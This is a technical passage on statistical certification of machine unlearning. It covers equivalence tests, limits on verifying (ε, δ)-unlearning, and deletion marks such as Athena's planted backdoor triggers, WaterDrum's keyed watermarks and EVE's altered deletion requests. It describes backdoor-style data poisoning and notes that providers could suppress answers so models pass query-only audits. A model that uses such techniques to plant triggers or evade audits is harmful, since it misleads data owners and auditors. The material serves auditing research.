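| 25% | 35% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 13% | 3.4% | 0.001% |
| 0% (false positives) | 5% | 1% | 0.0001% |

When 10% of the mark remains, the detector misses it about seven times in eight at α = 5%. At α = one in a million, it finds that residue about once in 100,000 tests, and a company that removed only half of the mark would pass almost 99% of the time. The stricter threshold protects companies from false accusations but makes the test more likely to clear a company that has not fully removed the mark.

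Yang and Yeung (2026) report an extreme case in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small language models invented facts and then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 unlearned models. For each model, their test ranked the losses on four deleted facts among the losses on invented facts the model had never seen. With only four of these comparison facts, the deleted facts can take just 70 different sets of places in the ranking, so the p-value can't fall below 1/70. Because they tested up to 20 models at a time, they needed p-values as low as 1/400 to reject a model. All 820 models passed, and would have passed however much they remembered. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 possible sets of places, and the same kind of test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

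### Reversing the hypotheses

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that two treatments work equally well. A small, noisy trial will often find no significant difference, whether or not there is one. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on equivalence. Of these, 67% claimed equivalence after merely failing to find a significant difference, and only 23% had set an equivalence margin in advance and used a suitable test.

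Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can reject effects above a stated size. The researcher makes "the effect is at least this large" the null hypothesis and looks for evidence against it. To rule out large effects in both directions, researchers use *two one-sided tests* (TOST).

For example, an earlier experiment found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. A repeat with 184 participants found a difference of only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. An insensitive experiment could have given the same result, but TOST rejected any difference of 0.384 points or more, with a p-value of 0.004.

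When only one direction matters, the procedure is a *non-inferiority test*. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, makes the null hypothesis that a new drug is worse than an established one by at least a margin M. A certificate of deletion needs hypotheses of the same form:

H₀: r ≥ Δ (at least Δ of the mark remains)

H₁: r < Δ (less than Δ remains)

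Here Δ is the smallest remaining amount of the mark that the certificate rules out. If the auditor tests H₀ at the 5% level, a model that kept Δ or more of the mark has at most a 5% chance of wrongly getting the certificate.

The auditor can run this test alongside the ordinary mark test. Sometimes the two together show that a mark is present but smaller than Δ. Sometimes neither test rejects its null hypothesis, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call that result inconclusive. Failing to get the certificate therefore does not prove misconduct. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearned language models with the original ones on retained text. The average scores for narrative voice in Dutch were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin of 0.1, but the data were too weak to establish equivalence.

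Unlearning research often reverses the hypotheses. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, measures "forget quality" as the p-value of a test that compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. It treats the two models as indistinguishable if p > 0.05. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that this score measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Every method in its comparison scored worse when the forget set was five times as large, because the test then had more power.

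Yang and Yeung measured how much it matters whether a test looks for a difference or for equivalence. Their more powerful difference test rejected 498 models and left 322. They then applied TOST, an equivalence test, to the 322, with a margin based on how much retrained models differed from one another. Only 28% passed as equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

### How small a residue the auditor can certify

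The auditor adds 1.645 standard deviations to the reading of 0.02 to get a 95% upper bound on the average of T, which is 0.02 + 0.1645 ≈ 0.184. Dividing this bound by the original 0.5 gives 37%, so the auditor can certify that less than 37% of the mark remains. Even a reading of exactly zero would lower the bound only to 33%.

A smaller bound needs more coefficients. Let γ be the accepted probability of clearing a model that kept Δ of the mark, and β the probability that a model with no mark fails to get the certificate. The number of coefficients is then

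n = ((z_γ + z_β)·σ / (Δ·a))²

With γ = 5% and β = 20%, so that a clean model passes 80% of the time, z_γ + z_β is about 2.49. For σ = 10 and a = 0.5, this gives:

| Certificate | Coefficients needed | Mark's strength before deletion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% remains | 9,900 | 5 |
| Less than 25% remains | 40,000 | 10 |
| Less than 10% remains | 250,000 | 25 |
| Less than 5% remains | 990,000 | 50 |
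| Less than 1% remains | 25 million | 250 |

With the same error rates, detecting the full mark takes about 2,500 coefficients. Detecting a residue of one twentieth takes 20² = 400 times as many. With the 10,000 coefficients in the running example, a failure to detect the mark can reliably certify only that less than half of it remains.

The last column doesn't depend on σ or a, so it gives a rough idea of what the published marks could certify. When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 with random crops, the p-value corresponded to a single Gaussian score of about 4.2. A mark of that strength could certify only that less than about 60% remained. With 10% of the images marked, the score was above 26, enough to certify that less than 10% remained.

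These figures assume that the original strength was exactly 0.5. If 0.5 was a reading with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true strength might have been as low as 0.34, and 0.184 would then be 55% of the original. In *Through the looking glass*, Schumi and Wittes (2011) describe a precaution against this kind of uncertainty in drug trials, where researchers base the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the established drug's effect.

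Some unlearning methods may also push T too low. Gradient ascent, for example, might leave a clearly negative correlation with the key, which would also be a trace of the marked data. To rule out residues in both directions, the auditor can use two one-sided tests (TOST) with margins of −Δ and +Δ. For Δ = 5%, this raises the number of coefficients required from 990,000 to about 1.37 million.

Statistics can't determine which Δ is acceptable. Drug regulators have settled on conventions for some purposes. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule that a copy of a drug is bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A properly retrained model must also be able to meet any limit set for deletion. Yang and Yeung first tried fixed limits that seemed reasonable, but their retrained models met all of them in only one of 45 cases.

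### What the certificate assumes about the detector

A faulty detector lowers the power of an ordinary mark test but doesn't cause wrongful accusations. When a test instead certifies deletion because no mark was detected, the same fault causes wrongful clearances. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that an insensitive trial makes treatments look more alike than they are. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial that accidentally gives both groups the same mixture of two treatments. The results would probably show no difference, leading to the conclusion that the new treatment was not inferior.

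An auditor who uses the wrong key makes the same kind of mistake, because T will be close to zero for almost any model. Drug regulators require evidence of *assay sensitivity*, which means that a trial could detect a difference if there were one. For deletion, the natural evidence is a strong reading from the same detector on the model before deletion. Without it, the auditor can't distinguish a mark that the provider removed from one that the model never learned. For example, the 1% mark in the classifiers trained on centre crops was too faint to detect even before deletion.

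The detector must also behave the same way after deletion. Suppose unlearning adds noise to the weights and doubles the standard deviation of T from 0.1 to 0.2. A reading of 0.02 is then consistent with a residue of up to 70%, but an auditor who still uses the old standard deviation would certify that the residue is below 37%.

Random keys can't fully solve this problem because, under the certificate's null hypothesis, the model depends on the key, so the real key and the control keys are no longer interchangeable. The auditor has to assume how a partial mark would affect T, for example that it adds 0.5r and leaves the noise unchanged. The guarantee against wrongful clearance depends on this assumption, unlike the guarantee against wrongful accusation, which holds for any model.

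### What (ε, δ)-unlearning implies for any test

Unlike residual mark strength, (ε, δ)-unlearning is a property of the method, and its definition puts a number on how often any test can detect that unlearning was incomplete. Let S be the set of models on which the detector reports a mark. A retrained model R is in S with probability at most α, so for an unlearned model U the definition gives

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε·α + δ

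This holds for every detector, including those that see only the model's outputs. Applying the definition to the models outside S gives a minimum for the missed-detection rate:

Pr[U ∉ S] ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − α − δ)

*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits this way of reading privacy guarantees to Wasserman and Zhou and to Kairouz and colleagues. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply it to unlearning in a model of how regulators could enforce deletion. The table uses the stricter of the two limits, with δ = 0.

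| ε | Highest possible detection rate at α = 5% | Highest possible detection rate at α = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.00027% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 2.2% |

If a method satisfies the definition with ε = 1, even the best test at α = 5% will find nothing in at least 86% of cases. The auditor should therefore expect the detector to find nothing after good unlearning, but the power calculations show that this is also common after poor unlearning. In the running example, a 10% residue gives a detection rate of 12.6% at α = 5%, which is within the limit for ε = 1. If T follows the bell curves of the example, a guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.007 would allow a residue of this size.

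The same limit complicates accusations that a provider failed to delete data. The 5% false-positive rate (α) applies to retrained models. If a regulator accepts ε = 1 as sufficient deletion, a compliant provider that uses approximate unlearning may fail the test up to 13.6% of the time. To keep that risk at or below 5%, the auditor has to lower α to about 1.8%.

### Why a test can refute a small ε but not confirm one

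If ε were 10.8 and δ negligible, a detector with α set to one in a million would report a mark after unlearning at most about 5% of the time, because e^10.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.05. An auditor who gets such a detection can therefore reject, with about 95% confidence, any claim that ε is 10.8 or less. A detection at α = 1% rules out only values up to 1.6, and one at α = 5% rules out only exact unlearning.

A detector that finds no mark gives no corresponding upper limit on ε. The definition covers every possible set S of models, while a detector checks only one set. The company might have removed the pattern this key reveals and kept everything else the model learned from the pictures. The true ε would then be very large, but this detector would find nothing.

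Researchers who can repeat training and unlearning many times can estimate ε from the error rates of their tests. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use

ε̂ = max{ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR]}

where FPR and FNR are the estimated false-positive and missed-detection rates. If a detector flags 60% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones, the estimate is ln(0.60/0.05) ≈ 2.5. The rates need confidence intervals. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a test that correctly flags a single case and has no false positives so far. Taken at face value, this can imply that ε is infinite, though two more trials could remove the evidence that ε is above zero.

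Triantafillou and colleagues try many tests for each deleted example and keep the largest estimate, since a weak test's failure is little evidence of the quality of unlearning. But a better test that nobody tried could still give a higher estimate. Sarmasarkar and colleagues likewise report only lower bounds. In differential privacy, *DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes researchers who called their models private with ε = 0.001, although they had trained them without any privacy protection.

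Swapping the null and alternative hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Triantafillou and colleagues use "trained on everything, then unlearned" as the null hypothesis and "retrained" as the alternative. After perfect unlearning, the two kinds of models have the same distribution, so no test could reject this null hypothesis more often than its error rate allows. The null hypothesis in a certificate has to include a specific amount of the mark, such as 5%.

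Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, prove that an auditor who sees only an algorithm's outputs, and assumes nothing about them, can't keep both kinds of error small. For example, suppose a secret key splits an enormous list of outputs in half, and retraining always gives an output from one half while unlearning always gives one from the other. Someone with the key can tell retraining from unlearning with a single output. Without the key, an auditor who sees a few thousand outputs of each kind will probably find no repeats and no pattern. Shi and Ma also show that both errors can be small if the outputs follow a simple pattern, such as two bell curves with the same spread.

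Rare events cause a related problem when δ = 0. If unlearning reveals one of the photographer's pictures once in a billion runs and retraining never does, no finite ε satisfies the guarantee, but an auditor will almost certainly never see the violation. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that nobody can verify a guarantee with δ = 0 from outputs alone. It also shows that verifying a privacy guarantee takes at least as many samples as exposing a violation of it, so the strongest guarantees are the hardest to check. An auditor in a real dispute usually has one unlearned model and no retrained ones.

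An upper bound on ε therefore requires a proof about the unlearning method and evidence that the provider ran it correctly. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes the same division in differential privacy, where the algorithm's guarantee gives the upper bound and the audit gives the lower bound.

### From the mark to the data's influence

If the mark was strong before deletion, a low reading lets the auditor at least reject the hypothesis that the provider did nothing. Under that hypothesis, T would still average 0.5, and a reading of 0.02 or less would occur about eight times in 10 million. This is the certificate test with Δ set to 100%. A low reading doesn't show what the provider did, however. Further training for another purpose might also have weakened the mark, and in a black-box test a filter on the outputs could have hidden it.

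The claim that little of the mark remains is stronger. It requires a small upper bound on r, which is possible only if the mark was very strong before deletion and the detector still works the same way.

The photographer wants to know that little of the pictures' influence remains. To conclude this from the mark, the auditor must also assume that unlearning removes the mark no faster than it removes everything else the model learned from the pictures. Under that assumption, certifying that 95% of the mark has been removed also certifies that at least 95% of the rest has been removed.

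Removing the pictures' content should also tend to remove the mark, because the two entered the model through the same training updates and a provider without the key can't easily single out the mark. In the simplest model, the average of a list of numbers, the relation is exact, because subtracting half of an entry's contribution removes half of its mark and half of everything else. A random mark also gives the auditor a clear baseline of zero, whatever the settings used for retraining. Comparing whole models is harder. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) notes that a test for identical distributions can reject unlearning most people would consider successful, because valid retraining procedures can produce different distributions.

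Yang and Yeung provide some indirect support for the premise. They mixed the weights of the original and retrained models in different proportions and tested whether the mixtures retained the deleted facts. The closer a mixture was to the retrained model, the more often it passed the test. But mixing changes all the weights together, which is the most favourable case for the premise. These models also carried no mark.

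However, they also tested reworded versions of the deleted facts on unlearned models that had seemed close to retrained ones on the sentences used in training and unlearning. The models' loss on the reworded facts was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Methods that change the loss on the forget set mostly suppressed only the wording they had trained on. A random string at the end of a novelist's stories is also a fixed sequence of characters, so such a method might remove it while the model still knows the plots.

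An average can also hide what remains in a few classes. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) found in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* that standard checks can miss influence that acts through related features, cancels out or affects only a subgroup. Similarly, if a mark is spread over 1,000 classes and unlearning removes it from 990 but leaves it untouched in the other ten, the average residue is only 1%. A certificate of "less than 5%" would be correct, but the model would still retain everything it learned from the photographer's pictures in those ten classes.

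A provider can also hide knowledge without removing it. Yang and Yeung took models that still contained the facts meant to be deleted and lowered the scores of the correct answers. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that relied only on querying it.

Even before unlearning, a mark can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. The green-list test, for example, missed documents that the pretrained models had learned. The premise that a mark fades along with the other traces of the data is probably safest when the mark is spread across the features the model uses for its task and the unlearning method moves all the weights towards the retrained model. It is weakest when the mark is an appended string and the method only raises the loss on the exact text. A provider could test the premise for a given method by measuring the mark and the other traces at several stages of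 unlearning. Without such measurements, the auditor should certify only how much of the mark remains.

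## Marks tested on models after a deletion request

To certify a deletion, an auditor needs a mark whose reading is strong before the request and falls predictably as the provider removes the data's influence. Most of the marks described so far only had to show that a model had learned from someone's data. Researchers have also built tests specifically for deletion requests, the first of which plants deliberate errors.

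### Athena: a trigger that should stop working

*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses a backdoor as the mark. Each participating data owner randomly picks four pixel positions (the trigger) and one class (the target label) and keeps them secret. The owner sets those pixels to a fixed value in some of their pictures, gives these pictures the target label whatever they show, and uploads them with the rest. If the target label is "frog", the trained model will classify almost any picture with the trigger as a frog. For text, the trigger is four secret words that replace some of the last 15 words.

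After requesting deletion, the owner adds the trigger to n new pictures, sends them to the model and counts how often it answers with the target label. This requires only the model's top answer. The hypotheses are:

H₀: the provider deleted the owner's data, and the trigger works with probability q

H₁: the provider kept the owner's data, and the trigger works with probability p

With ten classes, q is about 10%, because a model that never learned the trigger gives the target label only by chance. The owner can estimate q by testing another random trigger that nobody has used. The owner can estimate p by querying the model before the deletion request, which also confirms that the model learned the mark.

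If the answers are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With a threshold of t successes, the error rates are

α = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t to n

β = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to t − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and β is the missed-detection rate. For n = 30, q = 0.1 and a threshold of 10 successes, α is about 0.0005. If the provider kept the data and the trigger works 95% of the time, the owner will almost never see fewer than 10 successes.

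The preprint, *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), gives the main result. When 5% of users took part and marked half of their data, 30 queries were enough to bring both error rates below one in 1,000. The final version reports these figures for 30 queries and α = 0.001:

| Data | Classes | Success if kept (p) | Success if deleted (q) | Missed-detection rate |
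|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 10 | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 93.9% | 0.08% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| News articles (AG News) | 4 | 95.6% | 26.5% | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Newsgroup messages (20News) | 20 | 75.4% | 4.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A membership inference test with the same number of queries and the same α missed 95% of the undeleted data on CIFAR-10. Marking the data lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

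Wrong labels make a very strong mark. In one experiment on the handwritten digits, a single user marked 100 pictures, less than 0.1% of the training data. The trigger worked 77.5% of the time, and the missed-detection rate was about 4 in 100 million. The radioactive marks in the earlier ImageNet experiments kept the correct labels and needed a much larger share of the training data. But Athena works only if the owner supplies the labels, and anyone who looks through the marked pictures will notice the wrong ones.

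### Why individual owners face higher error rates

The very low missed-detection rates in the table come from success rates averaged over many users, and individual users did worse. Sommer and colleagues simulated a rule under which a user accuses the provider only if the user's own estimated missed-detection rate is also below 0.001. Under this rule, single users failed to detect undeleted data in 3.8% of cases on CIFAR-10. When three users pooled their results, the failure rate fell below one in 100,000.

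Relying on an average can also understate the risk of a false accusation. A few users whose data had never been in the training set still had triggers that worked very often. Sommer and colleagues think other users had chosen similar triggers with the same target label. The binomial formula allows for chance in each of the 30 answers, but a trigger that works by coincidence can affect all 30. In an extreme case, q could average 10% because one trigger in ten always works and the others never do. The test would then wrongly accuse the provider 10% of the time, even though the formula gives α = 0.0005.

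Control keys would solve this problem, as they do for other marks, but ranking the real trigger and label against 999 unused combinations on the same 30 pictures would take 30,000 queries.

### When the trigger still works some of the time

Under Athena's hypotheses, the data is either kept or gone. In most of the experiments, the researchers had never trained the model on the "deleted" users' data. Sommer and colleagues suggest that providers could use the test to measure approximate unlearning, but they didn't try it on any such method.

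Suppose approximate unlearning weakens the trigger until it works 30% of the time. With 30 queries and a threshold of 10, the owner will miss the trigger about 59% of the time, or about 94% of the time if it works only 20% of the time. More queries help as long as the trigger works more often than chance. With 100 queries and a threshold of 21, α is about 0.0008, and the owner misses the 30% trigger less than 2% of the time.

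One experiment shows how a trigger fades when a provider filters out suspicious pictures. Sommer and colleagues imitated this filtering by removing some of the marked CIFAR-10 pictures before training, then tested the model with 30 queries at α = 0.001.

| Marked pictures left in the training data | Trigger success | Missed-detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.7% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50% | 80.6% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
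| 30% | 25.2% | 80% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 99.9% |

The trigger's success is not proportional to the amount of marked data left. With half of the marked pictures removed, the trigger kept about 83% of its original advantage over chance. With 70% removed, it kept about 18%, and with 90% removed it worked no better than chance.

The last row shows a risk in certifying deletion this way. Each participating user had marked only half of their pictures, and the unmarked half stayed in the training data throughout. The model in that row therefore learned from about 55% of each user's pictures, yet the test would have cleared the provider 99.9% of the time.

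### WaterDrum: a score for how much remains

*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) aims to give owners a score for the share of the forget set that still influences a language model. After scaling, the score should be 1 before deletion, 0 after complete deletion, and 0.3 if the model still reflects 30% of the forget set.

Each owner has a different key. A novelist would mark their stories by having a language model reword them in a way that depends on the key, and the provider would train its own model on the reworded stories together with other owners' texts. After requesting deletion, the novelist would prompt the provider's model with the openings of the stories and measure, from the text alone, how strongly the continuations carry the mark.

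The rewording uses a watermark from Lau, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Waterfall*. A language model paraphrases the original text one token at a time, and the program influences each choice as follows:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for more probable tokens.
2. The key and the last few tokens determine a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
3. The program adds a fixed wave to the scores in this order, which raises the scores at some positions and lowers them at others.
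4. The program restores the normal order and picks the next token. It then repeats the process with a new shuffle.

The wave can be a sine wave, a square wave or another shape. With a square wave that is high over the first half of the shuffled vocabulary and low over the second, the method amounts to a green-list watermark whose green list is the first half.

The shuffling keeps the text natural, because the wave raises any given word's score about as often as it lowers it. It also makes the mark detectable, because the differences between the model's own word scores average out over many shuffles, while the wave stays in the same place and adds up. Lau and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a vocabulary of three tokens whose scores are 3, 2 and 1. Over all six possible orders, the average score at every position is 2.

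To test a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct the shuffled order at each token and finds the token's position rᵢ in it. The score is in essence the average height of the wave φ at these positions:

score = (1/n) Σ φ(rᵢ)

This is a correlation detector, like those used for pictures. Without the mark, or with the wrong key, the tokens are spread across the wave and the score averages about zero. Suppose the wave is +1 over one half of the vocabulary and −1 over the other, and 60% of 200 tokens fall in the +1 half. The score is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is about 2.8 standard deviations above zero if the tokens are independent.

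A trained model can reproduce the mark in its output because language models tend to reuse short word sequences from their training text. Different keys produce unrelated shuffles, so one model can carry many owners' marks.

### Separability and calibration

Lu and colleagues collected 8,000 research paper abstracts, 400 from each of 20 subjects, and treated each subject as one data owner. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on the marked abstracts. For each abstract, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, had it write ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and averaged their scores. They also marked TOFU, the benchmark of questions about invented authors.

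They then judged the score by two criteria. The first, *separability*, is that in a retrained model, a text from the retain set, tested with its owner's key, should score higher than a text from the forget set, tested with the deleted owner's key. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen retained text scores higher than a randomly chosen deleted one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

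The second criterion, *calibration*, requires the average score to be proportional to the share of the forget set that the model learned from:

average score ∝ k/|F|

Here |F| is the number of texts in the forget set and k is how many of them were in the training data. Lu and colleagues retrained models on the retain set plus 0% to 100% of the forget set, in steps of 10%. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how closely the scores followed a straight line through zero. R² can be far below zero because the line has to pass through zero even when the scores don't.

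Similar texts in the retain set make both criteria harder to meet. For example, two newspapers may report on the same football match, and only one may request deletion. Lu and colleagues simulated this by giving another owner a duplicate of every text in the forget set, either an exact copy or a paraphrase written by GPT-4. The duplicates stayed in the retain set.

| Duplicates in the retain set | AUROC, abstracts | AUROC, TOFU | R², abstracts | R², TOFU |
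|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| Paraphrases | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| None | 0.965 | 0.928 | 0.963 | 0.923 |

Lu and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L, a common measure of how much of the original text reappears in the model's answer. Its AUROC was 0.974 on the abstracts without duplicates, but only 0.334 on those with exact copies. This is unsurprising, since a model that learned a text from one owner can also reproduce it when another owner prompts it with the opening.

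However, most of WaterDrum's advantage in separability seems to come from rewording. The second owner marked the copies with a different key, so the paraphrasing model worded them differently from the originals. The provider's model in the WaterDrum experiments was therefore never trained on two identical texts, whereas the models for the ROUGE-L test were trained on unmarked text that included identical copies. When Lu and colleagues tested ROUGE-L on models trained on the marked abstracts, its AUROC with exact copies rose to 0.979, slightly above WaterDrum's 0.957.

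WaterDrum was still clearly better calibrated. On the marked abstracts with exact copies, its R² was 0.987, compared with 0.774 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L does worse because a model retrained without the deleted text still shares some phrases with it, and nobody knows how many without retraining. When Lu and colleagues subtracted the retrained model's ROUGE-L value, R² on the unmarked abstracts was between 0.923 and 0.998. A keyed score doesn't need this correction because its baseline is already about zero.

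The experiments with duplicates don't cover reposted copies of the marked text, which would carry the novelist's own key.

### Other watermarks in the same test

Lu and colleagues also replaced Waterfall with three watermarks that companies could use to mark their own models' output. They first had to adapt these watermarks, because the methods change text as a model generates it and are designed for a single key holder.

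| Watermark | AUROC | R² | Time to check one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.015 seconds |
| Green list | 0.871 | 0.996 | 0.34 seconds |
| SynthID | 0.549 | −17.0 | 0.39 seconds |
| EXP-edit | 0.789 | −17.1 | 166 seconds |

The green list had the best calibration but was worse at separating one owner's texts from another's. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may suit cases with only one data owner. EXP-edit, which works through the random numbers used to pick each token, and Google's SynthID did poorly on both criteria. SynthID's result may be partly due to a different paraphrasing model, since its software did not support the one used for the other watermarks.

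### What the marks revealed about four unlearning methods

Lu and colleagues used WaterDrum to compare four approximate unlearning methods on the abstracts. They measured the deleted owner's mark and the marks of owners whose data was supposed to stay.

| Method | How it changes the model | Deleted owner's mark | Other owners' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Trains for one more pass on the retain set | Much of it remained | Partly preserved |
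| SCRUB | Alternately pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and trains on the retain set | Much of it remained | Partly preserved |
| KL minimization | Increases the loss on the forget set while trying to keep predictions on the retain set unchanged | Almost gone | Mostly lost |
| Task vectors | Trains further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model | Almost gone | Mostly lost |

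None of the unlearning methods came close to the result of retraining, which removes the deleted owner's mark and preserves the others. The pattern was similar when three or five of the 20 owners requested deletion. Gradient descent and SCRUB may also save little compute. Fine-tuning often takes only a few passes over the data, so even one extra pass over a large retain set can take almost as much compute as retraining.

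KL minimization and task vectors lowered the reading for the deleted owner, but they also removed most of the signal from owners who had not requested deletion. The low reading may therefore reflect general damage to the model, which no longer reproduces any owner's word sequences. An owner who checked only their own mark would have missed the other losses and been satisfied with the result.

The other owners' marks, which are in the retain set, can also show whether the detector still works on the changed model. A strong reading from before the deletion can't show this. If these marks are as strong as before, the detector still works and the drop in the reading is specific to the forget set. If they have faded too, the auditor should not certify the deletion based on a low reading.

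A novelist usually won't have another owner's key, but could mark some stories with a second key and leave them out of the deletion request. The novelist would have to let the provider keep using those stories, which would need to be similar to the deleted ones in number and style.

### From AUROC and R² to a verdict for one owner

Lu and colleagues suggest that owners and providers could use the score to negotiate how much unlearning is enough and what compensation is due. To certify unlearning, an auditor would need to know how often an unlearned model that kept, say, 10% of the forget set's influence would score below the chosen threshold. Neither AUROC nor R² provides this error rate.

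AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds in one number, so it is a poor guide to performance at any particular threshold. If the scores of retained and deleted texts followed two bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.965 would put them about 2.6 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would then find the mark in about 59% of retained texts. Other distributions with the same AUROC would give a different detection rate. Lu and colleagues measured this rate directly on the fine-tuned model before any deletion. At a 1% false-positive rate, it was 50% with 13 generated tokens and 90% with 59.

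These figures are for marks at full strength. If every text kept a tenth of its mark, the two bell curves would be about 0.26 standard deviations apart, and the detector would find the mark in about 2% of texts.

Averaging over many texts could help greatly. If the errors for one owner's 400 abstracts were independent, the average of the full marks would be about 51 standard deviations above zero. By the calculation for spread-spectrum marks, that would be enough to certify that less than 5% remains. But the owner scores all the answers with one key, and averaging doesn't remove the error that an unlucky key causes. The auditor could estimate the size of this error by scoring the same answers with many unused keys. Lu and colleagues gave each owner one fixed key and averaged over three training runs, so their results don't show how much the average score varies between keys.

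R² gives a rough idea of the precision. If the scores of the 11 retrained models run evenly from 0 to 1, an R² of 0.963 means they typically miss the line by about 0.06. At the lowest value in the table, 0.889, they miss it by about 0.1. A model that learned from 5% of the forget set could therefore easily score zero, so this evidence isn't precise enough to certify that less than 5% of the set remains. Individual models may also deviate more than averages of three runs.

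A more basic difficulty is that the models in the calibration test learned from only some texts in the forget set, while an approximately unlearned model learned from all of them before the provider changed its weights. An unlearned model could score 0.3 because it fully retains 30% of the texts, because it retains every text more weakly, or because the unlearning method suppressed the exact wording and left the content. Lu and colleagues describe an unlearned model as if it had kept an unknown part of the forget set. This is a helpful way to picture partial deletion, but the calibration test doesn't check whether it is accurate.

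Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are not enough to guarantee unlearning, and that their score may not capture every way of measuring it. Before the score could be used to judge whether a deletion worked, researchers would have to measure its error rates on approximately unlearned models, knowing by other means how much the deleted data still influences them. An auditor could then set a margin and run the equivalence test needed for a certificate. Until then, WaterDrum is more useful for comparing unlearning methods than for certifying a single deletion.

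### EVE: putting the signal into the deletion request

Athena and WaterDrum can't help an owner whose unmarked data is already in a model. *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by altering the data the owner submits with the deletion request. Many approximate methods use the forget set to calculate weight changes, so the owner has some influence over the result.

The photographer would proceed as follows:

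1. Choose some target pictures that the model has never trained on but classifies correctly.
2. Slightly alter the pictures to be deleted, so that unlearning them will also make the model misclassify the targets.
3. Submit the altered pictures with the deletion request.
4. After the provider reports that it has finished, check whether the model now gets the targets wrong.

To find the alterations, the photographer calculates two directions in which the weights could move. One, g, would make the model misclassify the targets. The other, h, is the direction in which unlearning the altered pictures would move the weights. The photographer then adjusts the pictures to minimise

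1 − (g·h)/(‖g‖·‖h‖)

The cosine distance between two directions is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when the directions are the same. Data Taggants uses a similar idea to plant a mark during training. The calculation requires the model's weights or an imitation of the model built from its answers. The photographer also has to know which unlearning method the provider will use.

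Wang and colleagues tested EVE on four image collections with three approximate unlearning methods. After unlearning, the models misclassified all the target pictures. With one of the methods on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell only from 79.98% to 79.35%. The procedure took about four seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a backdoor method that must mark the data before the initial training. Continuing ordinary training on the altered pictures did not make the model misclassify the targets. A provider that only filtered the model's outputs to hide the deleted pictures would not produce the misclassifications either.

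EVE's null hypothesis, the reverse of Athena's, is that the provider did not carry out the unlearning. A false positive therefore means clearing a provider that did nothing, and the auditor can limit this risk by choosing α. Wang and colleagues reject the null hypothesis if the model misclassifies the targets significantly more often than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. This requirement is strict because a model that the provider left alone should classify most of the targets correctly.

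Their formula is unreliable when the model gets every target wrong, as it did in the experiments. The estimated variance is then zero, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at any confidence level, however few targets there are. An exact calculation avoids this. If the answers are independent, a model that is wrong 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, of getting all 30 targets wrong. The photographer would need at least 44 targets to bring this probability below 1%.

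A positive result means that the provider probably ran the agreed update on the submitted pictures. It doesn't show how much of the originals the model retains, because the update itself introduced the misclassification of the targets. A small update might change the model's answers for the targets while leaving much of the pictures' influence in place.

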